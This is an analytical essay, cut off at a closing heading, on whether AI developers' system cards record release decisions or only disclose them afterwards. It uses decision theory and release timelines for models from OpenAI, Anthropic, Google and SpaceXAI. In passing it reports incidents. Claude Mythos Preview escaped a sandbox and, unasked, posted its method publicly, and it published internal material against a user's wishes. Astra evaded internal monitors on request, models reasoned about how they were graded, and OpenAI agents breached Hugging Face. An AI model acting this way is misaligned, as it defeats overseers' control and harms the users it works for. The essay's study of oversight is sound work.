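# Do AI system cards record release decisions or only disclose them afterwards?

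## What a system card is, and what a record of a decision would be

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models, usually on the day the model is released. It describes what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for, how the model did on those tests, and what safeguards the developer has put around it. Much of a card consists of safety results, and these may be the grounds on which the developer decided to release the model. The developer may instead have decided first, on other grounds, and written the card to explain the decision to everyone else. The finished text could look much the same in either case.

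### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the much shorter model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained machine-learning model. NTIA (2024), in *AI System Disclosures*, summarised the usual contents for the US government: the developer's intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses, performance across different groups and settings, training and test data, and caveats. A model card helps its reader decide whether the model suits a particular purpose.

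Researchers at Meta proposed system cards in February 2022. A product such as a social-media feed runs on several models at once, and a card for a single model leaves out how they work together. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) therefore called for an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data, including protected information. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026), Meta's early example explained how Instagram ranks its feed. Instagram had been ranking feeds for years by then, so the card was clearly not the basis for a decision to launch.

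OpenAI kept the name "system card" but used the document for a different purpose. Its 2023 card for GPT-4 dealt mainly with dangers, such as false statements and help with cyberattacks, and reported that more than fifty experts had taken part in the testing. Later cards also reported judgments that bore directly on release. According to Samadi, the GPT-4o card rated the model's risk after safeguards as low or medium in each category OpenAI tracked, and OpenAI's policy at the time was to withhold any model that still rated high. Anthropic reported in its Claude 4 card that it had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than Claude Sonnet 4.

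Cards have also grown longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks, health advice, hallucination and other topics. OpenAI also revised the card after publication, adding six entries to its change log within four weeks, two of them for new appendices about other products.

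### The steps between training and the public

"Release" sounds like a single event, but a developer makes several decisions on the way there.

The first decision is whether to continue training. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test some of them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This documentation would be for a decision made long before any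 system card exists.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model. OpenAI set alignment tests that a version of Astra had to pass before staff could use it, and then restricted its use for a period. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring had covered all of Astra's tool-using work since 7 August, so OpenAI was running the model at least 27 days before it published the card. Internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught these failures, and the company paused access.

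The next stage is limited access, for outside testers and vetted customers. Astra went first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Some abilities may stay at this stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum Group. The tested model can therefore differ from the public one. OpenAI warned that some of its published Astra results reflect the special-access version, not the default one.

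General release, to the public or to any paying customer, comes last. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, when the first organisations got access, days before ordinary customers did. By then it had decided to keep training the model and to let its staff use it. The published card cannot have informed those decisions, although the test reports behind it might have. The card's account of internal deployment fits on one page.

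### Who decides

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. A threshold is the level at which a stronger requirement begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

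OpenAI staff put the model through automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group also considers a Safeguards Report. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release. These options don't include recommending that the model never be released, though the last one amounts to recommending a delay. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

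The group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, but the final decision belongs to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership may reject a recommendation or decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair.

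The board of directors sits above both. It can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay".

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses AI Safety Levels. On Samadi's reading of the Claude 4 card, Anthropic tests for abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action, and internal and external partners contribute to the choice of level. Claude Opus 4 was released under level 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under level 2. Google DeepMind puts comparable classifications in its model cards. But a level or classification is a conclusion, and to understand how the company decided, a reader would also need to know who reached that conclusion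 and what else they considered.

### Record and disclosure

A decision record is a document made at the time of a decision that sets out the options, the evidence, the standard applied, who decided and why. The minutes of a meeting can be one if they cover these points. An after-the-fact disclosure is information given to outsiders about a product or a decision once the decision has been made.

By OpenAI's own description, it keeps an internal file that is something like a decision record, and the system card is a public selection from it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI says it also documents its justification for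 accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. The assessment results go into a separate model report, and OpenAI publishes "details" of them in system cards or elsewhere at launch. It has also promised to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

When a card is written and whether it affects the release decision are separate questions, so it would be premature to conclude that cards only disclose decisions and that the file is the real record.

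Timing is about whether the document was written before or after the decision, and the release date is a poor guide to this. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* two days before release but apparently after the decision, since the document already stated that the company believed the safeguards were good enough for release and planned to make the model available soon.

Causation is about whether the reasons in the document determined the decision, so that different findings could have led to a different choice. In decision theory, a finding that could not have changed the choice has no value for it. When the document was written doesn't settle the question, because people can ignore a memo they had before a meeting, and a statement written a month afterwards can honestly report what persuaded them.

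An outside test of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, produced findings that reached OpenAI before release and led to a change. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had found that an early variant, with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the release followed on 17 November. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change improved one layer of protection. These dates don't show whether a worse finding would have stopped the launch.

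The table gives one example for each combination. The one at the top right is hypothetical.

| | The reasons governed the decision | The reasons did not govern the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Written before the decision** | SecureBio's preliminary findings of 30 October, after which OpenAI changed the model's own safeguards before launch | A Safety Advisory Group recommendation against releasing as planned, which leadership reads and rejects, as OpenAI's framework allows |
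| **Written after the decision** | The July 2026 post in which OpenAI explained why it had paused internal access to a long-running model | The corrected health-advice scores that OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, 19 days after release |

The July post belongs in the left-hand column only if OpenAI's account of its own motives is accurate, and the same problem applies to the column generally. Anyone can check a date, but checking a motive requires either records from the time or a case in which the developer visibly did something it would rather not have done.

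A card that appears at launch falls in the bottom row almost automatically. Its column is harder to determine, and the late date is not enough to decide it. System cards are also incomplete evidence, because developers write them for models that they release. When OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, the public learned the reasons from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Jackson (2026) discusses in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Someone who read only system cards would miss cases like this, in which a finding stopped a release.

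### Why the difference matters

If a system card reports how often a model oversteps its instructions in testing, a company considering giving the model access to its files can use that figure regardless of how the developer decided to release the model. But customers often also assume that the developer would have held the model back if the figure had been bad, and only evidence about the decision supports that assumption.

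A government that relies on developers to apply their own frameworks mainly needs to know whether those frameworks ever constrain their decisions. A system card can list many tests even if no result could have stopped a release. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but still objects to a private company making that choice. Even someone who is happy to leave the choice to the company would still want to see how it decided.

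NTIA observed that a reader of these documents struggles to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a card covers one topic at length and skips another, the cause might be the system itself or an executive's preference. Outside researchers have the same difficulty when a card doesn't discuss delaying the model's release. Perhaps nobody raised the idea, or perhaps somebody did and was overruled.

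Disclosure is useful even when it records no decision. It lets readers compare models, at least when developers report the same things, but often they don't. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For LLaMA 2, the company described the data only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Readers can also learn about risks from disclosure. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Anyone who planned to supervise Astra by reading its written reasoning needed to know that, whether or not it affected the decision to release the model.

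Critics can also hold a developer to a claim it has published. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the GPT-6.2 card section by section within four days of its release, skipping material he thought had to "be in the system card in case something goes wrong". Developers sometimes revise their claims too. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

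## What it means for a finding to be able to change a release

The value of information is a measure of how much better someone can expect to do by learning a result before making a choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the idea to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked it out for statistical sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) added the point that probabilities alone can't determine what information is worth, because the stakes matter too. The definition is:

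V = E[ max over a of U(a given the result) ] − max over a of E[ U(a) ]

Here a is an action, such as releasing or withholding a model, and U is a score for how good that action is by the decider's own standards. The first term covers a decider who sees the result before choosing, and so takes whichever action then has the highest expected score. E is the average of those highest scores across the possible results, weighted by how likely each result seemed beforehand. The second term covers a decider who has to choose before seeing the result, and so takes the one action with the best average score.

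If the test is free, V is never negative, because someone who waits for the result can still do what they would have done without it. The philosopher Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that V is zero only if every possible result leads to the same action, or if the decider already knows what the result will be.

The proof assumes that the decision-maker expects to take the result seriously and then act on it. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst option. The assumption can fail in a more ordinary way at a company where one group runs the tests and another makes the release decision, as at OpenAI.

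### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing an unsafe one loses 50, and withholding the model scores 0. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than 0, so without a test the developer releases it.

Suppose the developer now has a test that flags 80% of unsafe models and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Nearly half of the 170 flagged models are unsafe, and releasing one would lose about 18 on average, so the developer withholds them all. Of the 830 that pass, 810 are safe and 20 are not. The average score over all 1,000 models is (810 × 10 − 20 × 50) / 1,000 = 7.1, so V is 7.1 − 4 = 3.1.

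If the chief executive has already decided to launch whatever the test shows, both terms of the formula equal 4 and V is 0. The test is as accurate as before, and a system card could still report its results honestly.

V can also be 0 when the developer is sincere. Suppose the test flags only 15% of unsafe models, and still flags 10% of safe ones. A flag then raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 14%. With these stakes, releasing is the better choice until that probability passes one in six, or about 17%, so the developer is right to release despite the flag. The test would have to flag more than 18% of unsafe models before it could affect the decision.

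A developer's confidence that a model is safe can keep a finding from changing a release, just as a weak test can. If the developer uses the good test described above but starts out 99% sure that the model is safe, a flag raises the probability of danger only to about 7.5%, and release is still the better choice. This is a problem for outsiders, who can examine the test but not the developer's prior confidence.

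Medicine has a well-developed version of this calculation. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) worked out when a rapid test should affect how fever is treated in Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, a young child's fever had a 63% chance of being caused by malaria. Leaving costs aside, a test was useful only if that chance was below 3.2%, so they advised nurses to treat these children without testing. For patients aged five and over, the chance was 25%, within the 3% to 61% range in which a test could change the right treatment.

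Bisoffi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which health workers treated patients for malaria after a negative test. Someone who saw only the treatment register couldn't tell whether a nurse had good reason to discount the test or had simply ignored it. A reader of system cards is in much the same position when a developer releases a model despite a bad result.

Whether a finding can change a release therefore depends heavily on how strong the test is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for major release decisions, but models increasingly detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. If unsafe models behave well under test, the test catches fewer of them. In the example, once it catches less than 18% of them, no result can change the release decision.

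### Changes short of a refusal

So far we have assumed that a developer can only release or withhold a system. Developers can also release it later, to fewer people, or with stronger safeguards, and a finding might change the timing, audience or safeguards without putting the release itself in doubt.

The developer in the example could also have a third option, releasing only to vetted customers, which gains 4 if the model is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe. Without a test, limited release is worth 3.4, so general release is still better. When the good test flags a model, limited release is worth about 1.2 on average, which is better than withholding the model. The developer now releases all 1,000 models, 170 of them only to vetted customers, and V rises from 3.1 to 3.3. The test has become more valuable even though the developer never refuses a release, so someone who only counted refusals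 would wrongly conclude that the tests had no effect on its decisions.

*Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides on Bayesian decision theory, gives the basic theorem that if evidence is free and might change a choice, it is strictly better to postpone the choice until the evidence is in. But waiting is rarely free for a company with competitors. V is the most a developer should be willing to pay for the result, so if the weeks of testing would cost more than 3.1 in lost business, the developer in the original example should release at once. A developer that skips a slow test may therefore be acting consistently with its own estimate of the stakes. Outsiders may put the loss from an unsafe release far higher than 50, and for them the same test would be worth a much longer wait.

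How a finding affects decisions about safeguards and access depends on which version of the model the developer tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting tests both with and without safeguards. If the model without safeguards has dangerous capabilities, publishing its weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone run and modify it) is clearly unsafe, but it might still be fit to offer as an online service if it reliably refuses dangerous requests once the safeguards are on.

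Not every test needs to be able to stop a release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation of one debugging task, which can help developers repair a coding agent without affecting its launch. Other evaluations act as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure may block a launch even if average quality has improved. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to specify, before building an evaluation, which decisions depend on it and whether the decision-maker will rely on it alone or hand the results to experts first. When developers write in a card that testing "informed" a release, readers still need to know which choice it informed. If it informed only the wording of a usage policy, its effect was real but much smaller than most readers would assume.

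### When several reasons would each have been enough

The natural way to check whether a finding mattered is to ask whether the developer would have made the same decision without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. It is misleading when a decision is overdetermined, meaning that each of several reasons would have been enough by itself.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher named Doyle. It cited two incidents as examples of his lack of tact: he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and he had made obscene gestures at students. The trial court ruled that the Constitution protected the call to the radio station, and that Doyle should get his job back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with that reasoning. It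 held that once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board should have had the chance to show that it would have declined to rehire him anyway. The board could have considered the call, and even cited it in the official letter, without the call changing the outcome.

Suppose a developer cancels a model that failed an alignment test, and the model was also expensive to run and slightly worse than a rival's. If either commercial problem would have been enough reason to cancel it, the developer would have done so even if the model had passed. The developer can honestly give the failed test as its reason, but that doesn't show whether a failed test can stop the release of a model the company badly wants to sell.

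Releases can be overdetermined too, and this is probably the more common case. Good test results might be enough to justify a launch that a competitor's launch the week before would have brought about anyway. The card will include the test results but is unlikely to include the competitor's launch.

But a reason that fails the but-for test may still have affected the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The first assassin's shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died that day without it. Similarly, a safety team's objection might end a project that the finance department would otherwise have ended later. The law also allows for overdetermination, where each of two acts would have been enough to cause a harm. According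 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law holds both people liable if their acts were wrongful, even though neither act was necessary.

So a finding can be a cause of a decision even if the decision did not depend on it. Dependence is what matters to a customer who assumes that the developer would have held back a worse model. The most informative cases are those in which every other consideration favoured release, because then no other reason could explain a decision to hold the model back.

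Requiring certainty about what would have happened without the finding would also be too strict. The philosopher David Lewis extended his account of causation to chance events by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. If a bad result raises the chance of a delay from 5% to 60%, it has made a large difference, even if nobody can say whether the release would have been delayed without it.

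### A record without refusals

Because system cards cover released models, a collection of them will contain almost no decisions against release, however often developers make them. Statisticians call a closely related problem selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty with bail, where judges' earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. Readers of system cards have less information than the bank, which at least has a list of the people it turned down.

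In the original two-option example, a developer that acts on the good test releases 830 of 1,000 models, and every card reports a clean result. A developer that has settled on release in advance publishes 1,000 cards, 170 of which report a flag. A reader could tell the two developers apart only if the second reports its flags. If it omits the flagged results, neither set of cards contains a flag. A sincere developer with a weak test would also release flagged models and report the flags, so a flag in a card does not prove bad faith.

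Suppose that a reader does obtain a full list of the models that a developer considered for release, and that the developer stopped none of the 20 on it. This record does not show that the developer would never stop a release. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives a formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With n cases and no events, the upper limit on the true rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 20 cases, the limit is 13.9%. A developer that stopped about one model in seven would still release 20 in a row roughly one time in twenty. The limit would fall below 5% only after 59 consecutive releases.

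The formula is valid only if the cases are independent and each has the same chance of a stop. Twenty versions of one model family, reviewed by the same few people, probably provide less information than twenty independent cases. The list of candidates must also be complete. A sample of 20 published cards contains no stops because of how it was selected, so the 13.9% figure is meaningless for that sample.

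*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harms. The same question applies when a search finds no stopped releases. A company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a product nobody was expecting, so some stopped releases will leave no public trace.

A stop rate may also really be low because engineers repaired the faults before the final review. The developer that acts on the good test stops 17% of its models, so it has only a 2.4% chance of releasing 20 in a row. A developer that releases regardless of the result would do so every time, which makes an unbroken run about 40 times as likely from the second developer as from the first. But if the first developer also tests early versions, and repairs enough of them to cut the share it stops at final review from 17% to 1.7%, its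 chance of an unbroken run rises to 71%. The run is then only 1.4 times as likely from the second developer. We should therefore infer very little from an unbroken run unless we know what happened before the final review.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a company that pays for evaluations of an AI agent already in use. If the company has fixed its repair schedule in advance, or can't make repairs, the evaluations have no value, however accurate they are. Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings pile up. A backlog indicates that the company is short of capacity to repair, while acting on findings as they arrive indicates that it is short of information. This result is theoretical, and their data from a job-interviewing agent don't test it, but an outsider with access to dated change logs could check for a backlog.

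### Telling the two apart

The table sets out what to expect if findings could change a release and what to expect if the developer had already settled it.

| What to look at | Findings could change the release | The release was already settled |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does after a bad result | Delays, narrower access or new safeguards follow bad results more often than good ones | Plans look the same after good and bad results |
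| When results arrive | Early enough to alter the plan at a bearable cost | After the developer has committed to a launch |
| Repairs | The developer changes the model and tests it again before release | Findings sit in the queue past the launch date |
| The standard | The developer wrote down beforehand which result would lead to which action | The standard appears, or moves, once the result is in |
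| The strength of the test | Some plausible result would outweigh the reasons for release | Often no different, so a strong test proves little by itself |
| The full list of candidates | It includes models that the developer stopped for safety reasons | It includes none, even though serious faults reached the final review |

Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Any developer can write that it took safety results into account, whether or not those results could have changed the release, so the statement is almost no evidence that they could. Holding back a finished model for six weeks while a competitor sells a similar one is expensive, and a developer that had already decided to release would have little reason to do it.

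## When the documents appear: evidence from dates

If a developer publishes a card three weeks after a release, nobody outside the company could have used it to object beforehand. It is harder to tell whether the developer itself had the results in time, and dates only sometimes help.

### How late the cards have been

Several cards were late in 2025. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before it published the card. The newsletter Transformer got some information about the safety testing by asking OpenAI, so at least part of the testing apparently came before the card.

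In April 2025, OpenAI chose not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had put through a safety evaluation.

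xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, took longer. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that Grok 4 was already on the market without a safety report. In its later card for Grok 4.1, xAI (2025) linked to a Grok 4 card whose file name contains the date 20 August, so the gap was at least 34 days. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run.

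Documentation for updates to existing models can be late too. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, and published the safety results 24 days later in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The gaps in 2026 are shorter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists 12 August as the date Grok 4.6 went on the European market, and the model's card has the same date. But SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the launch announcement for the next model, has two paragraphs on safety and no link to a card. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 referred readers to a card that was already available.

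| Period | Model | Release | Card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (history) | OpenAI deep research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Not exact |
| 2025 (history) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| 2025 (history) | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | No card |
| 2025 (history) | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| 2025 (history) | Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, from the file name | At least 34 |
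| 2025 (history) | GPT-5 update | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None linked from the announcement | Unclear |

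Late cards seem to have become rarer, and new legal deadlines may have helped. But the table probably exaggerates the change. Journalists wrote about several of the 2025 releases because the cards were missing, and OpenAI published the o3 card on time (see the o3 row) in the same month that it published nothing for GPT-4.1.

Google is hard to place in this trend because its public list, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, has only one "published or updated" date for each card, and a revision replaces the earlier date. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, more than two months after that model's first card. Seven cards for Google's open Gemma models, including those for the first and second generations, share the date 25 February 2025. The date for Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026, might therefore be when the card first appeared or when it was last changed.

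A late card may also contain work done after the release. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI compares its model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 internal research tasks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, the day after Grok 4.5 came out. Unless SpaceXAI was one of the "trusted partners" with earlier access to GPT-5.6, it ran the comparison too late to affect its own launch. The comparison has little to do with safety, but SpaceXAI gives no dates for the card's cyber and biology tests either.

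### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute about a late card began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview". Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer pointed out that week that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Critics cited three sets of promises, which Nolan and Kahn reviewed in April. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had promised to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. The reports were to include adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment", which is close to a promise to publish the evidence behind a release decision. A voluntary G7 code in October 2023 called for public reports on what systems can and can't do. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about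 its risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in them.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April. It called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version of the model family.

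Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked, for example, results from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Kahn and Nolan reported that he suggested Google might not have finished its safety tests, even by mid-April, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results until every Google user had the model. The dates fit both explanations equally well, but the missing results could have influenced the launch only under the second.

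Google published the longer report in late June, about three months after the preview. In August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name outside testers and give exact testing timelines. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI" (the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body).

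*Time* magazine then reported that Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Both of Google's statements can be true. But if *Time* had the order right, the institute's findings played no part in the decision to release the preview, although they could still have affected the final version.

It is arguable whether Google broke its commitments by publishing late. The passages critics quoted contain a promise to publish but no deadline, and Google could reply that a preview is not a full release. That reply is rather weak, since Google was also offering the model widely to American college students. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain the role of governments in its risk assessments, but it didn't answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model.

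### Internal use before publication

A card that appears on release day can still be late if the developer's staff have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). It published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, and then gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap between internal use and publication was at least 27 days.

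Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely. For 24 hours, it blocked the model from internal tools that would let it act on company systems, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. They combined their findings into one recommendation to proceed, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The public could first read about this decision six weeks later.

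The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a closed-off computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded and, without being asked, also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another case, it put internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. The model had therefore posted material on the public internet before its card was published.

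Anthropic couldn't have published the same card in February, because it learned about these incidents from the internal use and adjusted the training several times in response. A card written on 24 February would have been shorter and more reassuring. OpenAI also learned from internal use, and it based the monitoring system for Astra's customers on the one it used for its own staff. Outsiders would have benefited from a short notice in February about the internal deployment, followed by the full card.

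### Which version the developer tested

A reader can't tell from a card's date when the developer ran the tests, or on which checkpoint. Anthropic states that, unless otherwise noted, the results for Mythos Preview come from the final version with safeguards. The exceptions include the 24-hour review, which used an early version, and some of the work on dangerous capabilities, which used a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Andon Labs, an outside tester, also tested earlier versions, and found aggressive behaviour in competitive simulations. Anthropic compared rival companies' models with an earlier version that it expected to be less robust than the final one.

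SpaceXAI similarly states in its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 that results come from the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it notes otherwise. This helps customers, who want to know about the product they are buying, but it is weaker evidence that a finding could have changed the release. A developer can test the final checkpoint only once it exists, when a delay is hardest to accommodate. Developers therefore need results both from earlier checkpoints, while changes are still easy to make, and from the final one, because the model may have changed since the earlier tests.

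Older models' scores can also change. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at their launch. The card's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore unreliable evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released that model. A card may also leave out a version. The one OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

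### Edits after release

Developers often change cards after publishing them. On 9 September, six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI rewrote the card's section on metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of concentrating on the task. OpenAI added examples of this reasoning and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". On 22 September, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later, it added an appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. In October, the top of the card still read "Published September 3".

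Corrections to results are more interesting, because they raise the question of which numbers the decision-makers saw. OpenAI corrected Astra's health-advice scores, also on 22 September, because an evaluation had been misconfigured. SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after launch, including those for self-harm requests and for HackerBench, a test of whether the model helps with hacking. If executives had the original figures before launch, they were relying on wrong ones.

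Both models stayed on the market after the corrections. This is only weak evidence that the scores mattered little to the release, because the errors may have been small or the corrected figures may have been better than the originals. A correction would be much more informative if it took a model past a limit the developer had set in advance.

Other edits look like fixes to a rushed final draft. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated its account of an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The Fable 5 card had described a change to the grading of one test that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Anthropic also rewrote parts of that card after changing the model's safeguards. This gives current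 customers a more accurate description, but a reader who wants to know which safeguards were in place at launch needs the original text. A change log helps with this in a way that Google's single date per card doesn't.

### A document published before the launch

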